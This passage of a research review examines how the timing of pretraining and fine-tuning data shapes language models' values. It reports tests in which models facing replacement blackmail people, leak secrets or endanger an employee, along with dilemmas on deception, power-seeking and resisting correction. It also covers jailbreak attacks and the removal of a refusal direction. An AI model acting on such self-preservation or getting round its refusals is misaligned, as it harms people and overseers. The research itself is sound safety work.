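where *α* and *β* are the weights it gives to the two features. If both weights are 1, the model admits the problem 27% of the time. If fine-tuning raises *α* to 2, it does so 73% of the time. The features are the same in both cases, and a probe would find them equally well.

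Steering the honesty feature from 2 to 4 raises the first model's figure to 73% and the second's to 99%. So the same direction steers both models, even though one usually invents the report and the other usually doesn't. A successful steering experiment shows what a model does when someone else sets the feature's activity, but not how active the feature would be without steering or how strongly that activity would affect the model's behavior.

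The prompts are another reason for caution. A model that predicts novels and news reports must be able to continue a text about a malicious person. A vector taken from such continuations shows that the model can portray malice, which it could do equally well even if it always acted kindly as an assistant.

Steering can even succeed when researchers can't read the result from the model's activity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors, which make a model carry out a task. They often worked even when the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate activity, did not reveal the correct answer at any layer. A small trained network recovered the missing information in five of ten such cases. Researchers therefore may not be able to monitor a direction that changes behaviour.

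### When post-training changes the values a model expresses

Post-training changed how strongly the same early vectors steered Olmo. Supervised fine-tuning made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness. The vectors for evil and sycophancy weakened only in the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference data without a separate model to score responses. Reinforcement learning caused little further change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that five kinds of moral concept already have separate directions after pretraining, and that post-training selectively strengthens or weakens them.

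In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the values that models express during post-training. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They first fine-tuned each base model on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. At regular checkpoints, the models answered each of 550 questions five times. The questions covered 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral.

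The researchers measured the size of a drift as the change in one of these average probabilities over a training stage, and its speed as the share of the stage that passed before the probability neared its highest or lowest point. When the smaller Llama model trained on WildChat, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was near its peak after 9% of the training steps. On Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer barely increased, while the probability of supporting immigration rose by 0.15. The same base model therefore came to express different values depending on the fine-tuning data, although neither dataset was designed mainly to teach values.

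Later preference optimization usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues thought this might be because the better and worse responses in common datasets tend to take the same position and differ only in style. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs of responses that take opposite positions. The table shows how much the smaller Llama model's probability of supporting immigration changed with UltraFeedback, a common dataset, and with the new pairs when the supportive response was marked as better.

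| Method | UltraFeedback | Pairs with opposite positions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (reinforcement learning with a model that scores responses) | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
| SimPO (a variant of DPO) | +0.18 | +0.15 |

The explanation fits DPO very well but not the other two methods, which changed the model no more with the new pairs than with the old ones. PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and the values drifted further when the researchers weakened it. Even with the common data, some changes were not small, such as SimPO's 0.27 increase in the probability of support on climate change. So whether preference optimization changes a model's values depends on the data, the method and its settings.

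The measure covers the positions that models take in conversation, not what they do in a task. WildChat's answers come from chatbots that often avoided taking sides, so a model that becomes neutral on every topic may have learned their cautious style. Because base models don't answer questions reliably, part of the early drift may just be the model learning to respond as an assistant.

These results are compatible with the early persona vectors, because *Value Drifts* does not cover pretraining and the persona vectors do not show how much weight each concept gets. In the example of the empty file, pretraining would build the features for honesty and completing the task, and fine-tuning would set most of the weight each one gets. If this account is right, early formation only partly supports the fourth premise, because the model's choice between the concepts can still change at the end of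 training.

### Traces of earlier preferences

A preference that a model learns early can survive later training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. The share of Democratic answers in the training data ranged from none to all. They then trained each copy again with a different mixture. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed the preference for one party's answers, however strong it had been. With DPO, the same balanced data left the preference almost unchanged, and a strong preference disappeared only when a clear majority of the examples favoured the other side.

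Copies that gave the same answers could still differ in how easily further training changed those answers. Some copies had mostly given Democratic answers from the start, while others had first learned Republican answers and then switched. Liu, Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned both groups on Republican answers. Among copies with three earlier stages of training, those that had first learned Republican answers changed 83% of their Democratic answers, compared with 28% for the others. Among copies with two earlier stages, the difference was much smaller (37% and 26%).

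So a preference that no longer shows in a model's answers can still affect how the model responds to further training. The two groups had seen different amounts of Republican material, so this is not an order effect as defined earlier. Seeing Republican answers at any point might have made them easier to relearn.

Pretraining can also leave value biases that persist through fine-tuning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which are language models fine-tuned on people's preferences to score responses during reinforcement learning. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Llama rated versions of "Freedom" highest, while one built on Gemma favoured "Love", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across ten reward models,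 those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The pretrained models already showed the same difference.

To find out how long the gap lasts, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma model with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training, then stayed about the same. Roughly 100,000 preferences largely removed it, but a gap between these models and a third family, Qwen, remained. This is good evidence that pretraining influences more than which concepts are available, because these reward models ranked the same answers differently. But Llama and Gemma differ in data, design, size and the course of their training, so the experiment can't show that the order of learning caused the difference. It also tested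 single words, which are very different from a decision about an empty data file.

### Predicting how values will generalize

If relations between a model's concepts govern how its values generalize, researchers should be able to predict the effects of value training from the model's internal activity. Sun, Conmy and Engels tried this with the chat version of Olmo 3 7B in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. To predict the changes during DPO without training the model, they recorded its activity on the better and worse responses in each DPO pair, took the difference, and measured how strongly that difference pointed in each value's direction. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

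However, DPO made the model less likely to refuse requests, and this accounted for most of the changes in its values. Sun and colleagues think most of their method's success probably came from just detecting this drop in refusals. A method can therefore predict changes across many values well with very little information about any particular one. The weakening of safety-related values doesn't contradict the finding that DPO made Olmo harder to steer towards evil, because a model can refuse less often without becoming more malicious.

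Liu and colleagues, whose measure of value generalization appeared at the beginning, made a broader attempt. They trained four base models from the Olmo and Qwen families on 49 values, one at a time, and tested the effect on 66 values in 11,188 situations where two values conflicted. Their best methods produced the correlation of 0.45 between internal similarity and generalization. It can't reach 1, partly because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. But this alone would still allow a correlation of about 0.89, so most of the shortfall must have other causes.

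The same internal directions also helped predict how firmly a model keeps to several values at once. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model on 64 sets of six values, then inserted into each model's conversations a response that violated its values. Models were more likely to return to their values afterwards if the directions for those values were more similar (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the written descriptions of the values did not significantly predict this.

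The models related the values to one another in much the same way. When Liu and colleagues compared the similarities between all 66 values across models and training methods, the average correlation was 0.84. Olmo and Qwen come from different developers and did not see the same text in the same sequence, so ordinary differences in training seem to have little effect on how models relate values. But both learned from broad collections of text, and nobody deliberately taught either model one value long before another. A model that was deliberately taught this way might relate its values differently, and researchers could use the same methods to check whether it also generalized differently.

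## Value training placed early or late in pretraining

Researchers can test the argument's conclusion directly by moving texts about values to a different part of pretraining, giving all the models the same post-training, and comparing the results. Three groups did this in 2026, and their findings seem to disagree. Minder and colleagues found that models made better moral choices when these texts appeared throughout pretraining than when they appeared only at the end. Tice and colleagues found that a small amount at the very end worked almost as well as a much larger amount spread over the whole run. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues often got the safest models by waiting until at least a fifth of the run was over to introduce such texts.

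### Reflections inside ordinary documents

Minder and colleagues assume that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining and that post-training builds the assistant from them. They wanted one of those characters to be a suitable basis for the assistant, so they added that character's comments to ordinary text.

1. A classifier scored the documents in a 500-billion-token collection for harmfulness. The researchers selected every document above a threshold, plus harmless documents of the same total length. Together these made up about 10% of all documents.
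2. A second model received a constitution with 35 articles on matters such as honesty, autonomy and power. It wrote a short first-person reflection on each selected document, 53 tokens long on average.
3. The researchers inserted each reflection at a random point in its document, after a marker that would later also introduce the assistant's answers. The model could not use the reflection to predict the rest of the document.

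They varied both what the model saw for most of pretraining and what it saw in the final stage, which gave four models.

| | Ordinary final stage | Final stage with all the reflections |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary text until then** | Ordinary model | Late model |
| **Reflections throughout** | Throughout model | Double model |

The late model and the throughout model learned from the same 2.7 billion tokens of reflections. The late model's final stage repeated the annotated documents as context, and only the reflections in them counted towards the loss. A fifth model never learned from the harmful documents.

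The researchers then fine-tuned all five models on the same 300,000 conversations. The answers in these conversations followed the constitution and cited its articles, so even the ordinary model learned something about the constitution.

### A larger advantage in the larger model

One test of the models' values has 678 questions based on the constitution, each with four possible actions. In one question, a town wants more households to join a composting programme. The correct action is to publish figures on landfill savings and let people decide, because the constitution rules out manipulation. The wrong actions include enrolling everyone automatically and hanging door tags that shame households that haven't joined.

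The models picked whichever option came first about 95% of the time, so counting their answers would have been useless. Minder and colleagues instead asked each question four times, with each option appearing once in each position, and added up the log-probabilities for each option. A fixed preference for one position then adds the same amount to all four options and cancels out. This method reveals a tendency in the model's probabilities, but a user who asked the question once would still usually get the first option.

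The other test uses the dilemmas that Chiu and colleagues wrote, which neither the reflections nor the post-training targeted. It measures how often a model prefers a risky action, such as deceiving people or seeking power. AI reviewers judged only 43% of the original risk labels clearly correct, so the researchers kept only the dilemmas with correct labels. The models ranked in the same order on the full set.

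The table shows the throughout model's advantage in percentage points.

| Comparison | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices than the late model | about 4 | 19 |
| Fewer risky choices than the ordinary model | 2 | 18 |
| More correct answers than the late model on hard constitution questions | about 7 | 14 |
| More correct answers than the ordinary model on hard constitution questions | about 6 | 18 |

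At the larger size, the model trained on reflections late in pretraining made risky choices about as often as the ordinary model.

The models also prioritized values differently. The researchers treated each dilemma as a match won by the value behind the chosen action, and ranked 16 values by their results. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest in the two larger models with reflections throughout. The others put learning and creativity first, although the constitution mentions neither. The throughout and double models agreed with the constitution's apparent priorities on 75% and 65% of the pairs of values that could be compared, against 28% to 32% for the rest. But with only 16 values, none of these figures differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance. In the smaller models, the reflections barely changed the ranking, and truthfulness came thirteenth in all five.

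The throughout model's advantage was largest in dilemmas about deception, power-seeking, privacy violations and gaming a performance measure. The ordinary model did best in dilemmas about resisting correction by humans. A model with firmer values may be less willing to let people change them, but some categories contain few dilemmas, so this reversal may be due to chance.

Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit of early reflections grows with scale. This is plausible, but it rests on two data points. The larger models also had more parameters, more training text and about five times as many reflections, so it isn't clear which of these mattered.

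There are also fewer independent runs than there appear to be. The late model branched off from the ordinary model shortly before the end of pretraining, and the double model branched off from the throughout model at the same stage. Every large-scale result for reflections throughout pretraining therefore depends on a single run. The published confidence intervals cover variation between test questions, not between training runs. Random variation between runs might explain a gap of 4 points, but probably not a gap of 19.

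### How post-training brought out the difference

The larger throughout model made 2.8 points fewer risky choices than the ordinary one just before post-training, and 18.2 points fewer afterwards. On the constitution questions, the throughout model scored 52.1% and the ordinary model 49.3% before post-training, which is not a significant difference. Afterwards they scored 66.7% and 55.2%. The gap between the models clearly widened, although the scores before and after aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had to word the questions differently for base models.

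The reflections seem mainly to have changed what the model learned from post-training, since one would expect a different result if pretraining had installed a value that post-training merely failed to erase. In the earlier experiment with reliable and unreliable tags, one stage of training also affected how much a model learned from the next.

The effect also depended on the kind of post-training. Minder and colleagues repeated the post-training with the same prompts but with the original answers from public datasets, which did not express the constitution's character. The throughout model then lost its advantage on the dilemmas. They call the missing step persona binding, in which post-training connects the assistant with the character from the reflections.

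To test whether content from pretraining could reach the assistant by itself, the researchers chose five articles and, for each one, post-trained the models only on conversations that didn't cite it. The model that had seen reflections throughout pretraining still cited the missing article, at 21% of the normal rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. This is good evidence that the assistant can draw on something it learned only in pretraining. We can't conclude much about timing from it, because the comparison was with a model that had never seen the reflections rather than one that had seen them late. The test also measured only whether the model cited an article, not whether it acted on it.

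The double model's results hint more strongly that earlier training matters. Its final training stage, identical to the late model's, cut risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9%, but that stage had little effect on the late model. Unlike the late model, the double model had already seen reflections throughout pretraining. The effect of the same late training therefore depended on what came before, as it would have to if order had a lasting effect. But the double model was seeing the reflections for the second time, and repetition alone might explain the difference.

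After further training on 60,000 chemistry education examples, all the models did worse on both value tests, but those trained on reflections throughout pretraining still scored higher than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier post-training restored most of the lost performance.

Minder and colleagues also conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining, but their experiments don't establish this. The answers in their post-training data came to about 76 million tokens, while the reflections came to 36 times as many. The researchers varied the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% without closing the gap, but kept the total at 300,000 conversations. They did not try a much larger set, preference optimization or reinforcement learning, any of which might have allowed the late model to catch up.

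### A small amount at the end

Tice and colleagues instead generated research papers, news articles, stories and other documents about AI systems that face a high-stakes decision and choose well. For each of 2,671 test questions, they produced about 2,800 documents describing similar situations.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model received the documents throughout, at about 1% of the text, and another received them only in midtraining. A third received them after midtraining, in an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, half of which came from the documents. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization.

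The table shows how often each model chose the worse of two actions, including on the questions held out from the documents.

| When the documents appeared | Amount (tokens) | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 21.6% |
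| Very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 12.6% |

Among base models, those that received the documents later made fewer bad choices, even though the model that received them throughout had seen eleven times as many. This looks like a strong recency effect. Post-training then reversed some of the improvement, because its safety examples were mostly about dangerous or toxic requests rather than deception or power-seeking by an AI. The rate of bad choices rose by 4 points in the model that received the documents throughout, 14 in the model that received them at the end, and 18 in the model that received them in midtraining.

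The smaller rise fits Feng and colleagues' finding that early exposure helps a model retain a skill. But training on eleven times as much text could also make a tendency harder to lose, regardless of when the model saw that text.

The final difference between 13.2% and 15.2% is too small to settle which placement is better. It is hardly larger than the variation between prompt wordings, and the researchers trained only one model per condition. When they repeated the experiment with most discussion of AI removed from the web text, the order reversed, with 15.6% for documents throughout and 11.9% for documents at the end. When the prompt told these models that they were AI assistants, documents throughout did better again.

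The midtraining and very-end models are a fairer comparison because they received the same amount of the same material. After post-training, the midtraining model did considerably worse, with both the ordinary and the filtered web text, although it should have done better if earlier texts lasted better. However, the documents made up about 1% of the text in midtraining and 50% in the final stage, so concentration may have mattered more than timing. Both placements are also late, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen at the beginning of training.

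Tice and colleagues also trained models on documents about AI systems that behave badly. If what a model learns early persisted, the model trained on these documents throughout pretraining should have been among the worst behaved.

| When the documents about bad AI appeared | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
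| Very end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

After post-training, the model with the most exposure to examples of bad behaviour behaved better than the one with none. The researchers suggest that a model with a clear concept of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. They have no firm explanation, and the model had already started to improve during midtraining, while it was still receiving such documents. If their suggestion is right, early texts can teach a concept that later training uses to reduce the behaviour those texts describe. Early exposure would then matter, but it would not decide which values the model ends up with.

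### Resisting harmful requests

The throughout model's advantage in the dilemmas did not extend to refusing harmful requests. Minder and colleagues tested this with eight collections of attacks, including direct requests, role-play and persuasive rewording. For most attacks, they counted a success if at least one of five answers was harmful. All the models with reflections resisted the attacks better than those without, but the late and double models did better than the throughout model. The researchers suspect a recency effect, in which reflections seen just before post-training strengthen the refusals the model learns during it.

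Sam and colleagues studied this kind of safety in more detail. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and used three kinds of safety data:

- harmful web pages, rewritten to explain why the content is dangerous
- conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request
- harmful text containing a tag that marks it as potentially unsafe.

One model received this material from the beginning of training, one after 20% of training and one after 60%, and all three continued to receive it until the end. The two that started later trained only on safe text before then. A fourth model trained on safe text for the whole run.

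The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated the models' answers. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most probable. Sam and colleagues also used a safety-aware method that tracks ten possible continuations and discards the half with the highest predicted probability that the "unsafe" tag comes next.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with safety-aware decoding |
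|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Attacks with computer-optimized text added to the prompt | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Linear probes on the models' last layer separated safe from harmful text best when the safety data started at 0% of pretraining, especially if the data included the tags. Safety-aware decoding relies on this distinction, so it makes sense that the method usually worked best with the same models. But these models were not the safest under ordinary decoding.

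Minder and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that earlier safety training produces more robust models. The abstract supports that reading, but the detailed results are more mixed. When the model generates text in the ordinary way, a delayed start to safety training gives better results.

It is uncertain why a delay would help. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language and the world before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. Another possible explanation is that the safe text itself helped, because a later start also meant a longer period of training on purely safe text. The model that started at 60% first trained on 360 billion tokens of safe text, while the one that started at 0% had no such phase.

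The model that started safety training at 0% also received safety data for 2.5 times as much of the run as the one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that more safety data did not consistently produce a safer model. That is a fair reply for ordinary decoding, where the model with the most safety data was not the safest, but it is less convincing for safety-aware decoding, where the model trained the most to predict the tag usually did best.

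A related method is to insert a safety verdict after every hundred words or so of pretraining text. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found that this made a 1.7-billion-parameter model more resistant to four types of attack. The comparison model had never seen such verdicts, in pretraining or post-training, so the result supports the method but doesn't show whether timing matters.

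### Why none of the experiments isolates order

The three experiments differ in so many ways that their results can't simply be added together.

| | Minder and colleagues | Tice and colleagues | Sam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Throughout, final stage only, or both | Throughout, midtraining only, or very end | From 0%, 20% or 60% until the end |
| Amount | Equal for throughout and late; twice as much for both | 11 times as much for throughout | More with an earlier start |
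| Recency | Favours the late model | Favours the midtraining and very-end models | About equal |
| Scale | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens; 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 600 billion tokens |
| Main outcome | Choices between given actions; resistance to attacks | Choices between given actions | Resistance to attacks |
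| Variation measured | Between test questions | Between eight prompt formats | Between five sampled answers |

No group trained a model on the value texts only early in pretraining. A model that did well after training on them throughout pretraining may have benefited from seeing them early, from seeing them over a long period, or from seeing them alongside a wider variety of other texts.

Minder and colleagues come closest to isolating order because they kept the reflections and their amount the same. Recency can't explain their result on the dilemmas, since it should have helped the late model, but the learning rate might. They kept it constant for most of pretraining and lowered it steadily to zero in the final stage, so the late model learned from its reflections at, on average, about half the learning rate of the throughout model. The late model also saw all its reflections in one block.

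Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again at the start of each late stage, then lowered it to zero. The average rate for their late documents was about 70% of the average in pretraining. This may have helped late placement succeed in their experiment, but the difference between 70% and 50% seems too small to fully explain the result.

The content of the texts is probably more important. Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around their test questions, describing AI systems in similar situations and explaining which action they chose. Even the held-out questions had the same general subject and format. The reflections that Minder and colleagues used are comments on web pages, so a model has to generalize from them to a decision about, say, falsified data in a drug trial. A short block of text at the end may be enough to teach a model how to act in familiar kinds of situations,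 while less familiar ones may require longer or more varied training. The reflection experiment's results support this, since the advantage of the model trained on reflections throughout pretraining grew most on the hard constitution questions and the unfamiliar dilemmas.

Training another model could distinguish the main explanations. All its reflections would come in, for example, the first fifth of pretraining, followed by ordinary text and the usual post-training. It should do about as well as the model trained on reflections throughout if the benefit comes from starting early, and worse if the benefit comes from long practice. A further model, with the same block in the middle of pretraining and at the same learning rate, would show whether the block must come at the beginning or can come anywhere before the final stage.

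Even that experiment might not change the order in which the model learns concepts, and none of the three groups tracked when their models acquired concepts such as honesty. If the larger models trained on reflections formed a concept of malice as early as Olmo 3 did, within 13 billion tokens, then the model that saw reflections throughout pretraining got more than 97% of them after it had formed that concept. Starting the reflections from token zero would then mostly give the model practice with concepts it already had, rather than change the order in which it learned them.

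### Moral choices and refusals

In the reflection experiment, spreading the reflections throughout pretraining improved moral choices, but placing them in a late block worked at least as well for refusals. Adding more safety examples to post-training made refusals more reliable, although the benefit levelled off once they made up about 5% of the data. The added examples hardly affected moral choices.

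Refusals were also easier to remove. When Minder and colleagues removed a single direction associated with refusal from the models' weights, all the models became vulnerable to attacks. The models trained with reflections throughout pretraining still scored higher on the dilemmas and the constitution questions. The chemistry training also weakened refusals. It raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting value training early offered no clear protection.

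This is probably because refusing is a fairly uniform response to a recognizable type of request. A model can learn it late by connecting features it already has to a few standard phrases, and later training can break that connection just as easily. Moral dilemmas often lack such a cue, and the choice depends on how the model weighs several considerations. Learning to weigh them plausibly takes longer and does not depend on any one direction. If so, a developer could leave refusals until late in training but would have to start earlier on honesty, including in cases like the empty data file.

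But the researchers also measured the two kinds of behaviour differently. For refusals, the models wrote answers, and one harmful answer out of five was usually enough to count as a failure. For moral choices, the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to set options. A small shift in those probabilities can change the result of a forced choice without changing what the model would write. Written refusals can also break down when the format of a conversation changes, even if the underlying preference stays the same. Some of the contrast may therefore come from the tests.

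The results from Tice and colleagues also count against a strict division, because late documents greatly improved their models' moral choices. Researchers could examine the contrast more fairly by having both kinds of model write out what they would do in a dilemma, or by giving them tasks that involve tools. Minder and colleagues relied on probabilities because their models often hedged or refused when answering such questions freely, so this test will probably need larger models.

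## Teaching values before showing examples of behaviour

The models that Minder and colleagues trained on moral reflections clearly outperformed the comparison models only after post-training on examples of how an assistant with those values answers. Where value texts appear in pretraining may therefore matter less than whether they come before the demonstrations, the fine-tuning examples of the behaviour a developer wants.

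### Why the principles might have to come first

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which an assistant reports problems with its data. The assistant could do this because it values honesty, or because reporting a problem briefly is less work than writing a full analysis. Both motives produce the same answers in these conversations, so the demonstrations don't show which one the assistant has. The motives would produce different answers if the user insisted on a full report and inventing one took no effort, because only honesty would then give the assistant a reason not to invent it.

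Probability theory shows what a learner could infer from such examples. The odds of honesty against convenience change with each example as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(example | honesty) / P(example | convenience).

If an example is equally likely under both motives, its likelihood ratio is 1, and even ten thousand such examples don't change the odds. The learner then infers whichever motive had better odds at the start, and earlier texts about honesty could shift those odds toward honesty.

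An example that favours one motive has far more influence. Suppose earlier texts have set the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of honesty, and a demonstration then shows the assistant inventing figures. If an honest assistant would do this 10% of the time and a convenience-seeking one 90% of the time, the odds drop to even. A second such example lowers them to 1 to 9.

But this is Bayesian learning, so the texts would have the same effect if they came after the demonstrations. The ambiguity of demonstrations explains why a model needs to learn the principles at some point. Any reason to teach them first has to come from how gradient descent works, for instance from one feature crowding out another.

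### Different values from the same fine-tuning

Li, Wichers and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*, 2026) tested whether documents can determine which motive a model learns from demonstrations of behaviour. A model spec is a developer's document describing how its model should behave, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. After pretraining, and before training on the demonstrations, the researchers trained models on varied, generated documents that discuss a spec and the reasons behind it.

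In their simplest experiment, the demonstrations were conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone could have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just the taste. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another by attachment to America. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations.

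The copies generalized differently. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies given the documents and general instruction tuning but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four seeds, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

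Baines and colleagues tried to reproduce this with six models from different families. They pointed out that documents praising America might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever the demonstrations. To show that the documents change what the model learns from the demonstrations, the combination has to do more than the two parts do separately:

interaction = *T*(both) − *T*(demonstrations only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither),

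where *T* measures how strongly the model shows the value. With invented figures, if a model scores 0.30 with neither, 0.35 with the demonstrations, 0.45 with the documents and 0.70 with both, the interaction is 0.20.

Six of the twelve interactions that Baines and colleagues measured were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had a strong interaction for America (0.16) and none for affordability, while Mistral Nemo had the reverse (0.01 and 0.20). In three models, the America documents had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. The researchers trained each model only once and had to reconstruct some of the data, so part of this inconsistency may be noise. Even so, the cheese result seems to depend heavily on the model.

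### From conversations to tasks with tools

Li and colleagues also tested generalization to a more serious situation, in which a model working as a company's email agent finds out from the messages that it may be replaced and can prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The demonstrations were ordinary single question-and-answer exchanges without tools. The spec for this experiment explained how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

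The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added value training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone worked much less well than combining them with demonstrations. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same rate of harmful actions. But when the researchers increased the number of demonstrations with written reasoning to 80,000, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents as with them. Both rates were close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish the two versions. At least on this test, enough demonstrations with written reasoning can replace the earlier training on documents.

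The content of the spec also mattered. Li and colleagues compared a list of five rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that divided the rules into many subrules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions. Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations.

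This result held up better than the cheese experiment when Baines and colleagues repeated it. Their Qwen2.5 model with documents took harmful actions 6% of the time, compared with 44% for the model without them. When they replaced 2% of the demonstrations with answers that went against the spec, the rates rose to 31% and 65%, so the documents still helped. At 20%, the model with documents took harmful actions 67% of the time, the same rate as the original chat model. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only at 80%.

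### Reasons and stories in Claude's training

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reached similar conclusions while trying to stop Claude from blackmailing people in fictional scenarios. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test, keeping only those in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario, with added instructions to consider the assistant's ethical obligations. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new ones it usually also explained why. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and the difference remained when they gave every model the same number of examples.

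In an even more efficient set of examples, the user faced an ethical dilemma instead of the assistant, and the assistant gave careful advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens of these conversations did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and it did better in a broader audit. The crucial step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

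These experiments support teaching reasons, but they don't show that reasons should come first, because each answer contained both the reason and the recommended action. Including the motive makes a demonstration less ambiguous, which may be why it works better. Baines and colleagues found no such benefit when they added phrases about following the charter to their ship-dispatching demonstrations. But a phrase such as "under the Charter" mentions a motive without explaining it, so this was a much weaker treatment.

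Kutasov and colleagues did put principles first in another set of experiments. They trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably, then fine-tuned it on general conversations. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Some of the stories narrated a character's thoughts as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. The researchers suspect this portrayal of good mental health helped, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well.

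Format also mattered. Models recalled the constitution less accurately when the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers with the same content. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach them that the assistant makes things up.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, made a similar comparison with compassion for animals. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on about 3,000 documents scored 77% on their test of moral reasoning, while one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. However, the documents contained about 27 times as many tokens that counted towards training. The advantage disappeared after further fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. This later training included no demonstrations of compassion, so nothing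 in it trained the model to use what it had learned from the documents.

### Charter and profit

The strongest challenge to the method comes from Baines and colleagues' ship-dispatching experiments. They invented a trading world so that pretraining would not already have taught the models what to do there. In this world, an AI dispatcher assigns trade runs to crews. It can either follow a charter, which has qualification rules and tie-breaks but never mentions cost, or choose the crew with the lowest total price.

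1. The researchers trained base models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, or unrelated text.
2. All the models went through the same general instruction tuning.
3. They then learned from 8,192 demonstrations of assignments. In the ambiguous version, the charter and the lowest price always pointed to the same crew.
4. The test consisted of cases in which the two pointed to different crews.

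In two further versions of the third step, 164 of the demonstrations (2%) showed the dispatcher choosing between the motives. The table shows how often the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter in the test. The remaining answers include the most profitable choice, other crews, and responses in an unusable format.

| Documents before the demonstrations | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
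|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The first column of results confirms the basic idea. The demonstrations were identical, yet each model followed the motive described in its documents, and the one with the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time. The same pattern appeared less strongly in Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters mostly chose profit regardless of its documents.

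The 164 conflicting examples then overrode the charter documents almost completely. Using about five times as much midtraining text barely helped, and the model still followed the charter only 17% of the time. The conflicting examples also made the model follow the charter less often as the extra cost of the charter's crew grew, whereas this price difference had little effect after purely ambiguous demonstrations.

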